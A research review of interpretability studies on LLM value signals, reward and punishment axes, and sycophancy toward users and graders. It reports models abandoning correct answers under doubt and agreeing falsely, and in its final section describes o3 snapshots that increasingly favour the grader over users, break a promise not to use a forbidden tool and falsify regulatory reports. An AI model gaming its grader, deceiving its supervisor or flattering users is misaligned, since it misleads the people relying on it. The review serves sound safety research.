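*Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* cites work by Soligo and colleagues in which Gemma 3, an open model from Google, acted increasingly frustrated and distressed as its answers were rejected over several turns. A falling estimate of approval could explain this. But the model was also trained on many conversations in which people get frustrated after repeated criticism, and it might just be continuing that pattern.

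Standards learned in training and standards set in the conversation may partly share a representation. Jiang and colleagues built their value axis entirely from feedback in the text, but preference training on single words also shifted readings along that axis.

### New goals on an old signal

In *How's it going?*, the study behind the functional welfare axis, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) asked what reward does to a model when the rewarded behaviour has no meaning of its own. This is hard to test with ordinary tasks. If training rewards insecure code, for instance, the model may already associate such code with bad behaviour in general, and any change could come from that association.

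They therefore built a maze from emoji without obvious emotional associations (a card index, a triangular ruler and a receipt). At each step the model chose one of four directions. *functional-wellbeing*, a replication by davidafrica on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists the rewards as +20 for the goal tile, −10 for the bad tile and −0.1 for each ordinary step.

After training, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov averaged the activations for moves that led to each kind of tile and computed two vectors:

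reward vector = goal average − ½ (bad average + path average)

punishment vector = bad average − ½ (goal average + path average)

The vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine that davidafrica gives as about −0.85. Some of this comes from the calculation itself, because the cosine would be −0.5 if the three averages all differed equally from one another. The researchers also tried subtracting only the path average from each of the other two. Equally different averages would then give a cosine of +0.5, but the vectors still pointed in opposite directions. This is much better evidence that the model represents the two outcomes as opposites.

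The davidafrica replication found a cosine of −0.86 in the late layers of Qwen3-14B and −0.54 in Qwen3-4B. The second figure is too close to −0.5 to mean much by itself. In the larger model, the cosine was +0.15 early in training, so the opposition developed as the model learned the maze. A Llama model that never mastered the maze ended at +0.09. This suggests that a model has to learn what earns reward before the two directions become opposed, although there was only one failed run.

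The researchers then used the vectors to steer models in four tests outside the maze. The punishment vector made models report more negative states, backtrack pathologically, express more uncertainty and refuse more requests, including harmless ones. The reward vector had the opposite effects. The punishment vector also promoted words about failure and impossibility, and it aligned with directions for negative emotions. Vectors computed the same way before maze training showed little of this emotional structure.

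On mathematics problems and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, models' activations also lay further toward the reward end of the axis for correct answers than for incorrect ones, even among answers with similar confidence. The axis therefore carries some information about success that confidence does not. Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, interpret their value axis mainly as confidence.

The most important control swapped which emoji earned a reward and which earned a punishment. The effects followed the reward rather than the emoji itself. They also held across model families, sizes and reinforcement learning algorithms.

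More surprisingly, the effects largely persisted when supervised fine-tuning replaced reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples and never gives it a score, which makes it harder to argue that reward itself is responsible. Learning to pursue a goal may be enough to produce the effects, whatever the training method.

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov also added the vectors from a trained model to a copy of that model from before maze training, and all four steering effects appeared. They observed the effects even in models that had only learned to predict text. But in models without maze training, the axis did not distinguish the goal tile from the bad one. The simplest explanation is that the axis already influenced sentiment, confidence, backtracking and refusal, and that maze training connected the tiles to it.

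Preference training might similarly tie likely approval to a signal the model already had for things going well, with an answer that people like taking the place of the goal tile. The model might not even need to represent an audience, since a style that raters happen to like could become associated with success, as the ruler did.

This remains a guess, because a program, not a person, awarded the points in the maze. It is also unclear how far such associations spread. The researchers asked questions meant to reveal whether trained models liked the rewarded emoji outside the maze and found no clear effect, though the test was not rigorous.

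The axis may also combine two things that a study of approval would need to separate. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* argues that it mixes keeping track of whether a goal is being met with unhelpful reactions to failure, such as refusing harmless requests. If a reading fell after a user complained, the model might have lowered its estimate of how well it was doing, or it might have begun to react unhelpfully to failure.

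## Are these signals really value and prediction error, and do models act on them?

Researchers can read the functional welfare axis from a model's activations and change behaviour by steering along it, but neither result establishes what the axis represents. Two studies from late 2026 tested similar signals more strictly. Li and colleagues found a direction that separates good outcomes from bad ones, but its readings also depend on whether the model had advance information about the outcome, and not in the way a prediction error should. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, found that a model's activations often contain good information about which action is better even when the model picks the worse one.

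### Why reading and steering are not enough

A probe picks up anything that correlates with its training labels. A direction that separates wins from losses might represent value, a prediction error, positive wording or the memory of one event, and all of these could give the same accuracy. The information may also have no effect on what the model does. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied a finding from behavioural economics that people take more risk after a loss on paper than after one they have settled. A direction in Gemma 3 4B separated paper results from settled ones, even in new prompts. But steering along it at five strengths never changed the median bet, and the average bet rose slightly whichever way they steered.

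Steering can also succeed when the model doesn't normally use the signal being steered. Suppose one entry of the residual stream is 1 after a good outcome and −1 after a bad one, but no later layer uses it. A second entry is always 0, though later layers would respond if it changed. A direction that weights the two entries equally separates good from bad outcomes perfectly. If a researcher takes a run with a bad outcome, (−1, 0), and moves it along this direction until its projection matches a good run's, the entries become (0, 1). The model then behaves differently because the second entry has changed, even though its normal behavior doesn't depend on the outcome through either entry.

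Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this activating a dormant pathway. Replacing the whole vector can expose the problem, since the bad run would then become (1, 0) and its behaviour would not change. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points to a real case in their results. Changing one direction in a feed-forward block reduced the gap between the model's scores for two answers by 46.7%, while replacing the block's entire output had little effect (−8%). Other researchers have replied that effects of this kind can still be meaningful.

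Many different vectors can also have the same effect. For small pushes, steering by αv changes the model's output scores by about αJv, where J is a matrix of how sensitive each score is to each entry of the activation being steered. Adding to v any vector v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0 leaves αJv unchanged. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, built two sentiment vectors for Llama-3.1-8B by different methods. The vectors pointed in broadly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.54, but their effects on the text differed negligibly. That would also happen if neither vector did much, so the example is weaker evidence than it seems, although the mathematical argument doesn't depend on it.

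Psychologists have a similar problem with questionnaires, since a test of anxiety might measure poor sleep instead. They use the term "construct validity" for how well the evidence supports one interpretation of a measure over plausible alternatives. Li and colleagues apply this idea to their direction. If the direction measures how good an outcome was, its readings should agree across different wordings of the outcome and shouldn't vary with anything that leaves the outcome unchanged. The readings should also relate to future reward as theory predicts, and the model's choices should depend on them.

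### The same outcome with a different history

In Li and colleagues' maze, the model makes fifteen moves on an 11 × 11 grid and sees only its location and the neighbouring tiles. Each run with an announcement is paired with a run without one. Both runs use the same random draws, so their texts are identical until the announcement, and the same wind then carries both to the same kind of tile.

In the main comparison, the model received a message right after the wind with the change in its score, either as a number (+15 or −15) or in words. When asked, every model reported with perfect accuracy whether the score had gone up or down. The researchers also replayed the same moves with the tiles' roles reversed, so the outcome could not be inferred from the landing place alone.

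They then built a direction in one condition and tested it in another. In Qwen3-4B, a direction built from runs with numeric messages had an AUROC of 0.670 on new layouts with numeric messages and 0.648 with verbal ones. The direction kept 87% (0.148/0.170) of its margin above the chance level of 0.5 when the messages were verbal.

| Model | Signal kept from numbers to words | Signal kept from announced to unannounced runs |
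|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.61 | 0.34 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-4B after maze training | 0.97 | 0.40 |

Gemma's ratio of 1.61 exceeds 1 because its signal was weak to begin with (an AUROC of 0.579), which makes the ratio unstable. Transfer from words to numbers was less complete, between 0.37 and 0.88. Still, wording mattered much less than history in every model except Gemma.

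The history result is evidence against the idea that the direction simply measures how good the outcome was. In Qwen3-4B, the direction from announced runs had an AUROC of 0.830 on announced runs but only 0.580 on unannounced ones, even though the model had just read the same score message in both. In a version with no score message, where unannounced runs revealed only the landing coordinates, the AUROC on unannounced runs was 0.566. Telling the model its score therefore seems to have barely improved the AUROC, though the comparison is rough because the two versions split the layouts differently.

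Li and colleagues also replayed announced runs of Qwen3-4B, which had no score message, with one sentence changed. Swapping the good and bad announcements slightly reversed the average gap between good and bad outcomes one turn after the wind. In one pair of runs, the gap went from 16.5 to −5.1. Swapping the landing coordinates reduced the average gap by only 18%. Some difference was to be expected, because only the announcement named the tile. The coordinates didn't indicate points, and the next line gave the true location anyway. The announcement swap shows that the reading still relied on the announcement after the wind, but the runs with identical score messages are better evidence that history matters.

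A value estimate should also exclude points from the wind once the walker has received them, although landing on the good tile could still lead to more reward if the walker can step off it and back on. Li and colleagues therefore checked whether the direction helped predict the remaining reward beyond what position, turn, progress and surprise already predicted. In the four original models, it contributed less than 4% of the variance that the full set of predictors explained, well below the researchers' 10% threshold. After the event, the direction looks more like a record of the outcome than an estimate of the remaining reward.

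The readings before the wind fit value better. With γ at 0.95, a reward of 15 is worth 12.9 three steps ahead, then 13.5, 14.3 and finally 15, so value should jump at the announcement and then rise slightly. In Qwen3-4B, the direction separated good from bad as soon as the announcement came, and the gap grew by 0.15 standard deviations as the wind approached. The gap also grew in Qwen3-8B and GPT-oss-20B, but it shrank considerably in Gemma.

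### Testing for a prediction error

*An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error* (Talmi, Fuentemilla and colleagues, 2012) sets out three formal requirements for a prediction error signal. The signal must differ between outcomes that are better and worse than expected. It must vary with how likely the outcome was, for both wins and losses. It must also be the same for all fully expected outcomes, however good or bad they are, because the prediction error formula gives 0 for a certain loss or a certain win.

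Talmi and colleagues had 17 people gamble for real money at stated odds while a scanner recorded their brains' magnetic fields. A signal about 320 milliseconds after the outcome met all three requirements. Separate signals for the outcome and its probability appeared earlier, at about 200 milliseconds, so finding an outcome signal doesn't rule out an error signal elsewhere. An electrical response that researchers had long linked to prediction errors failed the test when the team looked at wins and losses separately.

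The announced outcomes in Li and colleagues' maze allow a similar test, because the wind is unavoidable and the model knows where it will land. A pure error signal should not separate good from bad outcomes when the score message arrives after an announcement, so its AUROC should be 0.5. Without an announcement, it should separate them well. With numeric messages, the actual figures were:

| Model | AUROC, announced | AUROC, unannounced |
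|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.830 | 0.670 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.827 | 0.692 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.751 | 0.579 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.886 | 0.942 |
| Qwen3-4B after maze training | 0.890 | 0.693 |

None of the announced figures is close to 0.5. In the Qwen models and Gemma, good and bad outcomes were easier to separate with an announcement than without one. In GPT-oss-20B they were harder to separate with an announcement, as they would be with an error signal, but 0.886 is much too high for outcomes that should cause no error. A model might not treat the announcement as certain, which would leave some error when the score arrives. That could help explain the GPT-oss-20B result, but not why announced outcomes were easier to separate in the other models.

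AUROC measures how reliably a reading distinguishes two groups, which depends on the spread within each group as well as the gap between their averages. Assuming bell-shaped distributions, if the average readings for good and bad outcomes differ by 2, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group, the AUROC is about 0.76. If they differ by only 1 but the standard deviation is 0.5, it is about 0.92. Unannounced outcomes could therefore produce a larger but noisier signal. The two columns also use different directions, each built in its own condition. A cleaner test would build one direction from unannounced outcomes, where the error should be largest, and use it to compare the size of the gap between good and bad outcomes with and without an announcement.

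The timing also fits value better than prediction error. An error should appear at the announcement and then return to about zero until the wind comes, but in Qwen3-4B the separation lasted through the turns in between. Attention could carry an old error forward, but a value estimate is a simpler explanation. There could still be an error signal in some other direction. The same test would be useful on the "dopamine neurons" of Xu and colleagues. They selected these neurons using paragraphs with large errors, so their results don't show whether fully expected successes and failures would look alike.

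### Can steer, but does the model depend on it?

In Qwen3-4B, steering along Li and colleagues' direction by a natural amount changed only a few moves, whereas a bad announcement changed about 41% of moves and a good one about 24%. Steering by six times the natural amount changed about half of all moves, compared with 3–4% for random directions, so the direction can influence behaviour. Removing the direction changed 8.2% of individual moves but hardly altered the response to announcements, which the direction was supposed to explain.

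Steerability means that pushing along a direction changes the model's behaviour, while natural dependence means that the model's ordinary behaviour relies on that direction. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the maze task of Han, Chalmers and Izmailov and repeated their tests to see whether training affects steerability and natural dependence differently.

| Test | Before training | After training |
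|---|---|---|
| Direction's share of the explained variance in remaining reward | 0.033 | 0.376 |
| Reduction in the good–bad difference in moves after removal at three layers | 1.8% | 19.3% |
| Moves changed by steering at natural size | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| Signal kept from announced to unannounced runs | 0.24 | 0.40 |

After training, the direction predicted future reward much better and the model depended on it more, even though steering changed fewer moves. Steering had less effect partly because the model had become more predictable, with twin runs that had the same outcome making identical moves 68% of the time, up from 30%. These results are the best evidence in the study for a value signal that affects choices. They also suggest that researchers who measure only steering could miss growing dependence.

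Even so, about four fifths of the good–bad difference remained after the removal, so most of the announcement's influence probably came through other layers, tokens or directions. The dependence on history also remained. These results come from one training run. In a second run, with smaller batches and a different schedule, the model earned less reward in the maze, and the direction's share of the explained variance reached only 0.088.

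### Choosing the worse action

Language-model agents often go back and forth between the same places without making progress. Luo and colleagues wanted to know whether, when this happens, the model lacks an estimate of which action is better or has one and doesn't use it. They tested two Qwen2.5 models and GPT-oss-20B in two settings.

In Grid, the model looks for a route across a 5 × 5 map. It sees only neighbouring cells, but the prompt lists everything it has seen so far. The researchers defined the value of a move by the shortest remaining path to the goal, treating unseen cells as free. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the model gets a reward between 0 and 1 for how well its purchase matches a request. The researchers valued a click on a product by having the model continue from that click 40 times and averaging the rewards.

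They then used linear probes to read these values from the model's activations before it began its answer, and compared the action with the highest probed value to the one the model chose.

| Model | Grid: only the probe was right | Grid: only the model was right | WebShop: only the probe was right | WebShop: only the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 1.8% | 43.9% | 8.3% |
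| GPT-oss-20B | 37.5% | 0.1% | 39.8% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 0.2% | 39.8% | 9.5% |

The gap is large, but the probes had an advantage because the researchers trained them on the correct values. The Grid prompt also contains the map, so a probe might learn simple rules, such as that moving up is bad when there is a wall above. The probes did beat Manhattan distance (the number of steps if there were no obstacles) where the model needed a detour, so they probably didn't rely on distance alone. But they could still have combined information about walls in a way the model doesn't.

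Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) checked for this more directly in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* by giving a linear predictor the raw information from the prompt. The predictor nearly matched the probe in estimating an opponent's simple strategy, but stayed near chance on quantities that required more calculation. In repeated games against a fixed opponent, the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. This result could hold even if the model doesn't use the probe's direction, because the comparison only measures how useful the available information would be.

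Reasoning before acting seems to narrow the gap. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-oss-20B navigate a grid with a key and a locked door. They used the model's moves to infer how much it valued each position, then estimated how much value a move gave up, given where the model seemed to believe it was. The average loss fell from 0.467 when the model had to move at once to 0.268 when it could reason first. Luo and colleagues' Qwen models have no dedicated reasoning mode, and GPT-oss-20B ran at low effort, so the gap Luo and colleagues found might be smaller in models that reason at length. But reasoning does not always close the gap. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports that 89% of a Gemma model's written rationales were correct, but that the model struggled to act well on this knowledge.

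### Making the choice follow the value

Luo and colleagues first tried to fix the models' choices by steering along the probe's direction. Steering by the amount the probe implied had little effect. Larger amounts worked at some layers, but with no consistent pattern across the two tasks.

The best direction for reading a quantity from a model's activations may differ from the direction in which the activations move when that quantity changes. Suppose a better action raises one entry of the activation vector by 1 and another by 10, but the second entry also varies a lot for unrelated reasons. A probe may rely mostly on the first entry because it is less noisy. If later layers use the second, steering along the probe's direction will have little effect.

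The researchers' alternative, which they call Natural Value Transport, estimates how activations normally move when value changes. In Grid, they compared pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one cell was free or blocked. For each pair, Δv is the change in the four moves' values, as read by a probe, and Δh is the change in activations. They then found the matrix B that minimises

Σ w‖Δh − BΔv‖² + λ‖B‖²

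where w is the weight of each pair and λ discourages large entries in B. To favour one move over another, they chose the change in values they wanted, δv, and added BδV, with δV = δv, to the activations, scaled by a chosen strength. In WebShop, the pairs were two products on the same page, and Δv was the difference in their estimated rewards.

These edits shifted preferences more consistently, mainly in later layers. Random edits of the same size did not, nor did edits that scrambled the learned relation between value and activations. The researchers then used the probe to pick the better action during a task and an edit to push the model toward it. Qwen2.5-32B's average reward in WebShop rose from 0.358 to 0.452, and the other two models gained about 0.03 and 0.04. In Grid, Qwen2.5-7B solved 30 of 100 maps, up from 14, while the larger models solved 6 and 9 more than before. Some of the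 improvement in Grid may come from a safeguard that replaced illegal moves with the legal move the probe rated highest.

The gains show that the probe's information is useful and can steer the models. To show that the models normally rely on value information, researchers would need to remove it and see whether the models' ordinary choices got worse.

Weak steering also doesn't prove that a model ignores the information. In Okcu and colleagues' grid, steering toward a particular move succeeded in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push. Replacing all the activations at one layer over the last 12 tokens of reasoning redirected at most 20.8% of choices. But adding a sentence that recommended the model's second choice usually made it switch to that choice, and did so in 62.5% of cases where its confidence in its first choice was over 95%. The decision may depend on earlier text through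 attention, and editing the activations of a few late tokens leaves most of that influence intact.

### What is left of the value interpretation

Li and colleagues' results still support the idea that there is a direction related to good and bad outcomes, and after maze training it comes much closer to representing value. But they count against the idea that the direction represents only how good an outcome is, regardless of what the model knew beforehand. It might instead represent the outcome together with what the model had expected. That is a broader claim than prediction error, whose formula does not fit the announced outcomes.

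Luo and colleagues' results support a more specific claim, that the models have information about the relative value of the available actions. A model could have this information without keeping a running estimate of how well things are going overall, and the study does not test for a prediction error. In Grid, the probe and the model both picked the best move in 40% to 64% of states, so "not used" is too strong. The models may use the information some of the time, or reach the same choice in another way.

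## Do models represent what users and graders will think of their answers?

Most experiments so far used mazes, games and mathematics problems, where nobody reacts to what the model writes. A model with an audience could represent that audience, for example by encoding that a user wants reassurance. It could also predict the audience's reaction, for example an 80% chance that this user will like a comforting answer. After the reaction, it could represent an approval prediction error. If approval counts as 1 and disapproval as 0, a complaint from this user would give an error of 0 − 0.8 = −0.8.

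There is good evidence that models represent their users and that these representations affect how sycophantic the models are. The best evidence that models predict how their answers will be received concerns graders, and most of it comes from behaviour rather than activations. Some studies record how models react to rejection, but none of them shows that the reaction depends on what the model expected.

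### What the user wants

When people ask whether they treated a friend badly, language models often assure them they didn't. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) suspected that models assume such people want comfort more than an honest opinion. They showed models a message and asked for three guesses about its writer. For messages about personal problems, the most common two-word phrase in the guesses was "seeking validation", which appeared in 12 to 16% of answers on average. For ordinary chatbot requests, the common phrases were mostly about creative writing.

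What a model writes about a user may differ from the information it uses to answer, so the researchers also looked for the assumptions in the activations. They had models score each message from 0 to 1 on nine assumptions, such as that the user wants validation, wants information or is right. They then trained linear probes to predict these scores from the activations, averaged over the message. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the probes explained 64% of the variation in scores on average, and 91% for the assumption that the user wants emotional support. The scores are only a moderately good guide to what users want, since those from the largest models had an AUROC of about 0.72 when compared with human annotators' ratings.

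Steering along the probes' directions changed how the models answered personal questions. Steering toward assuming that the user wants emotional support made answers more validating, and steering toward assuming that the user wants information made them less so. Contrary to the researchers' hypothesis, steering toward assuming that the user wants objectivity made the models hedge more. The effects on factual questions were weak.

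The researchers also steered along directions they had trained to detect sycophancy. This reduced sycophancy by a similar amount, but in the worst case it lowered the answers' quality, as judged by a reward model, by more than half. Steering the assumptions lowered quality by about 10% at most. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that assumptions about the user partly cause sycophancy. That is plausible, but they caution that the directions may instead capture features of the language that accompany the assumptions, or that another variable may be the real cause.

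These probes detect the model's representation of the user. They run on the user's message before the model has written anything, so their output is the same whether the model then comforts or criticises the user. A prediction of the user's reaction would have to differ between those two answers. The representation could still contribute to such a prediction, since a user's apparent wish for comfort is some evidence that they would like a comforting answer. The closest candidate for a prediction of users' reactions is still Jiang and colleagues' boundary axis, from the guessing game with replies of +1 and −1.

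Models can also be wrong about what users want. Cheng and colleagues showed people messages phrased to invite reassurance. When the messages were questions to another person, 94% of responses said the asker wanted reassurance or emotional support. When people imagined putting the same questions to an AI, only 58% expected that kind of reply. For posts from a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, the figures were 68% and 54%. The models still gave these messages high scores for seeking validation, as if the user were talking to a friend.

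If a model predicts approval from this picture, it will overestimate how much people like being comforted. But the gap may be smaller than it looks, because one group said what an asker was seeking, while the other said what they would expect from an AI. People might expect little comfort from an AI and still enjoy getting it.

### What the user feels

A user's mood is also relevant to this question. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text. The resulting vectors respond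 to situations as well as to emotional words. For example, the "terrified" vector was more active when a user who felt "really great" reported taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol than when the reported dose was 1,000.

The researchers then wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion should differ from the tone of a sensible reply. In one, the user has just put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency that a coworker recommended. The emotion readings at the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with those just before the model's reply. The later readings had a correlation of 0.87 with the emotional tone of the reply's first 20 tokens. The model therefore seems to register the user's emotion and then separately prepare the tone of its own answer.

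Neither reading predicts how the user will feel after seeing the reply. The vectors also track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, rather than staying active throughout a conversation. When a later sentence refers back to a person, the emotion linked to that person becomes active again, so the model can look it up through attention. A model could look up a user's earlier annoyance in the same way.

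The same vectors influence sycophancy. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made Claude more sycophantic, and subtracting it made Claude less sycophantic but harsher. In one test, a user believes that their paintings predict the future. Claude normally points out politely that people remember coincidences and forget misses. With the "loving" vector added, it called the paintings a gift and suggested painting "the sunrise after storms". With the "calm" vector subtracted, it swore at the user and told them in capital letters to see a psychiatrist.

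These results show that a warm tone and false agreement are connected inside the model, but that connection could arise without the model estimating what the user will think. Supportive people in stories and conversations tend to go along with others, and the model may have learned to continue text in that way.

It is also unclear which emotions affect sycophancy. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports that steering toward higher arousal, meaning more intense emotion, almost steadily increased agreement with a user's stated opinion on multiple-choice questions. Steering toward more positive emotion had less consistent effects. Yet steering Claude toward calm, a low-arousal emotion, made it more sycophantic. The tests were quite different, so both findings could be right, but together they give little support to the idea that one emotional setting makes a model sycophantic.

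### Agreement and flattery

Flattery and false agreement should rise and fall together if a single estimate of expected approval produced all sycophancy. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* by giving models simple questions along with a user's own answer, which was sometimes wrong. They used only questions that the model could answer correctly by itself. If the user believes that 18 − 12 is 5, a model that also answers 5 is agreeing sycophantically, and if it adds "You are brilliant", it is also flattering the user.

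The researchers computed a direction for each behaviour by subtracting the average activations of responses without it from those of responses with it. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the directions for agreeing with a false claim and agreeing with a true one were almost the same in the early layers (cosine similarity of about 0.99) but nearly at right angles by layer 25 (about 0.07). The direction for praise was nearly at right angles to both in every layer.

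Steering also separated the behaviours. In the same model, steering along the direction for false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the most affected of the other two behaviours changed by 1.0 point. The behaviours separated less clearly in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where steering for praise changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9. On harder questions about common misconceptions, steering for false agreement still changed it 4.5 times as much as true agreement.

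This is good evidence against a single "please the user" direction that directly produces both flattery and false agreement. A shared forecast of the user's reaction could still exist earlier in the model's computation. Someone who wants to be liked might compliment a person or concede an argument, and these actions have little in common apart from the motive. Vennemeyer and colleagues computed their directions from responses that already contained the agreement or praise, so the directions probably describe the behaviour better than whatever led to it.

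The split between true and false agreement may also arise because the model represents that the answer it is giving is false, which would require no information about the user. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how the split relates to honesty.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find separate features in Claude 3 Sonnet for sycophantic praise, sarcastic praise and "me too" expressions of sympathy. The sycophantic praise feature responds to dialogue in which characters flatter an emperor, so it seems to represent flattery by any speaker rather than how likely the model is to please its own user.

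False agreement may come in several forms. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared two cases in which a model gives in after a user objects. In factual cases, the model corrects a false claim, then accepts it. In opinion cases, it takes a neutral position, then endorses the user's view. The researchers trained a probe on factual cases to distinguish giving in from standing firm, then tested it on both kinds of case.

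| Model | AUROC on factual cases | AUROC on opinion cases | Cosine between the two steering directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.61 | −0.11 |

Gemma seems to represent both cases in much the same way, but Llama does not. In Llama, steering along two separate directions cut opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 14% for one combined direction.

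The direction that the two cases share in Gemma could represent a forecast of the user's approval. But every conversation in both sets contains an objection, and the probes read the activations after the model has replied to it, so the direction may represent only that the model has given in. The models also differ, so a result about sycophancy in one may not hold for another.

### How doubt and agreement spread through an answer

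A user who objects to a model's answer is judging it, and the model can respond to that judgment only if attention carries it to the tokens where the model writes its next answer. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, looked for the heads that do this. They asked two small models questions and then had a user express mild doubt, such as "are you sure?" Gemma-3-4B abandoned 40.7% of its correct answers, and Llama-3.2-3B 51.7%.

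The researchers trained a probe on each attention head to predict whether the model would give in. In Gemma, they compared the 32 heads with the most accurate probes to the 32 with the least accurate. The first group concentrated on the later part of the conversation, especially the user's doubt and the model's apology, while the second spread its attention more evenly. This fits the idea that the first group carries disapproval into the next answer. But the doubt and the apology are also the most recent text, so heads that attend mostly to recent text would show a similar pattern.

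| Share of correct answers abandoned | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Steering the heads away from sycophancy | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Random steering of the heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Steering the residual stream away from sycophancy | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Steering the attention heads worked best in both models, though in Llama even steering in a random direction had some effect. In Gemma, probes on the residual stream were up to 99.6% accurate, but steering there had no effect. Steering along a truthfulness direction made Gemma's answers more accurate but did not change how often it gave in to objections, so resisting an objection seems to require something besides factual knowledge.

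Genadi and colleagues have good evidence that information about the user's disapproval affects the model's next answer. But every user objected once, to the model's first answer, so the experiment can't show whether the effect depends on how much the model expected the objection.

Models that reason before they answer can also come to agree with a user's wrong answer as they reason. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) studied four such models on science questions that they could usually answer correctly. A user first talked about the topic and their personal connection to it, then asked the question and suggested a wrong answer. Duszenko cut the model's reasoning off before and after each sentence, had the model finish it 20 times from each point, and compared how often it reached the right answer. Duszenko called a sentence a sycophantic anchor if including it lowered this rate by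 at least 50 percentage points.

In one example, a user whose grandmother had lost her village to a tsunami suggested tidal waves as the answer to a question about tectonic plate boundaries. The model reasoned correctly for four sentences. In the fifth, it mentioned the village and leaned toward tidal waves, and the probabilities swung from the correct answer to the user's. The most common type of anchor, at 41%, was a plausible but false scientific argument. The model openly put supporting the user first in only 6% of anchors.

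The decision to agree seems to form gradually. Probes predicted sycophancy with 55 to 68% accuracy at the end of the prompt (chance is 50%) and 73 to 78% by the end of the anchor sentence. Duszenko correctly concludes that the prompt does not determine in advance whether the model will agree. But accuracy at the end of the prompt was already above 60% in three of the four models, so some of the tendency was probably there from the start.

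Other probes estimated how strongly the model favoured the correct answer over the user's, and in the best case explained 74% of the variation. These probes measure the model's own leaning, which might stem from the user's likely reaction or from a tendency to treat whatever the user has said as evidence. In one of the four models, a classifier given only the text of the reasoning detected anchors better than the probe did, so the probe may not always add much to what a reader could see.

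### What the grader rewards

Graders are easier to study than users in one respect, because researchers can specify exactly what a grader rewards. But a model that optimises for a good grade and one that optimises for what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues distinguish the two by changing what the model believes about the grader.

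Researchers train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers code that builds lists in a single compact expression, and users prefer explicit loops. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. The documents describe only what each party likes and never how AI models behave, so the copies have no example to imitate. Both copies then get the same programming tasks. If each copy writes in the style that the grader prefers in its documents, the model is following the grader's preferences rather than the users'.

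The opposing preferences are necessary because models infer what one party wants from what they know about another. In early experiments, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that European law required compact expressions. The model concluded that the leadership must want them too. When the documents say that the grader and the users disagree, the model can't follow the grader on the assumption that users want the same thing.

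As a check, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and tested whether the method could distinguish them. It mostly could, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers think this model had not learned its role well.

They then applied the method to four snapshots of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against European law, the results changed comparatively little over training. This makes it unlikely that the later snapshots had just become more willing to follow anything they had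 read.

Another experiment involved more serious preferences than coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

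| Snapshot of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so the main effect was that believing in an honest grader made it honest. In the early snapshot, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, probably because both contained a lot of text about honesty. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

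These results are the best evidence so far that models forecast the grader's verdict. To switch its behaviour in this way, a model has to use information about which of two actions the grader would prefer. But the forecast may be very simple, because a model that knows what the grader likes and habitually does it would pass this test without estimating how likely a good grade is. The experiment also measures only behaviour, so it doesn't show where in the model the information is represented or whether it takes the form of a value estimate. The model receives no grade during the test, so it has no prediction error to register.

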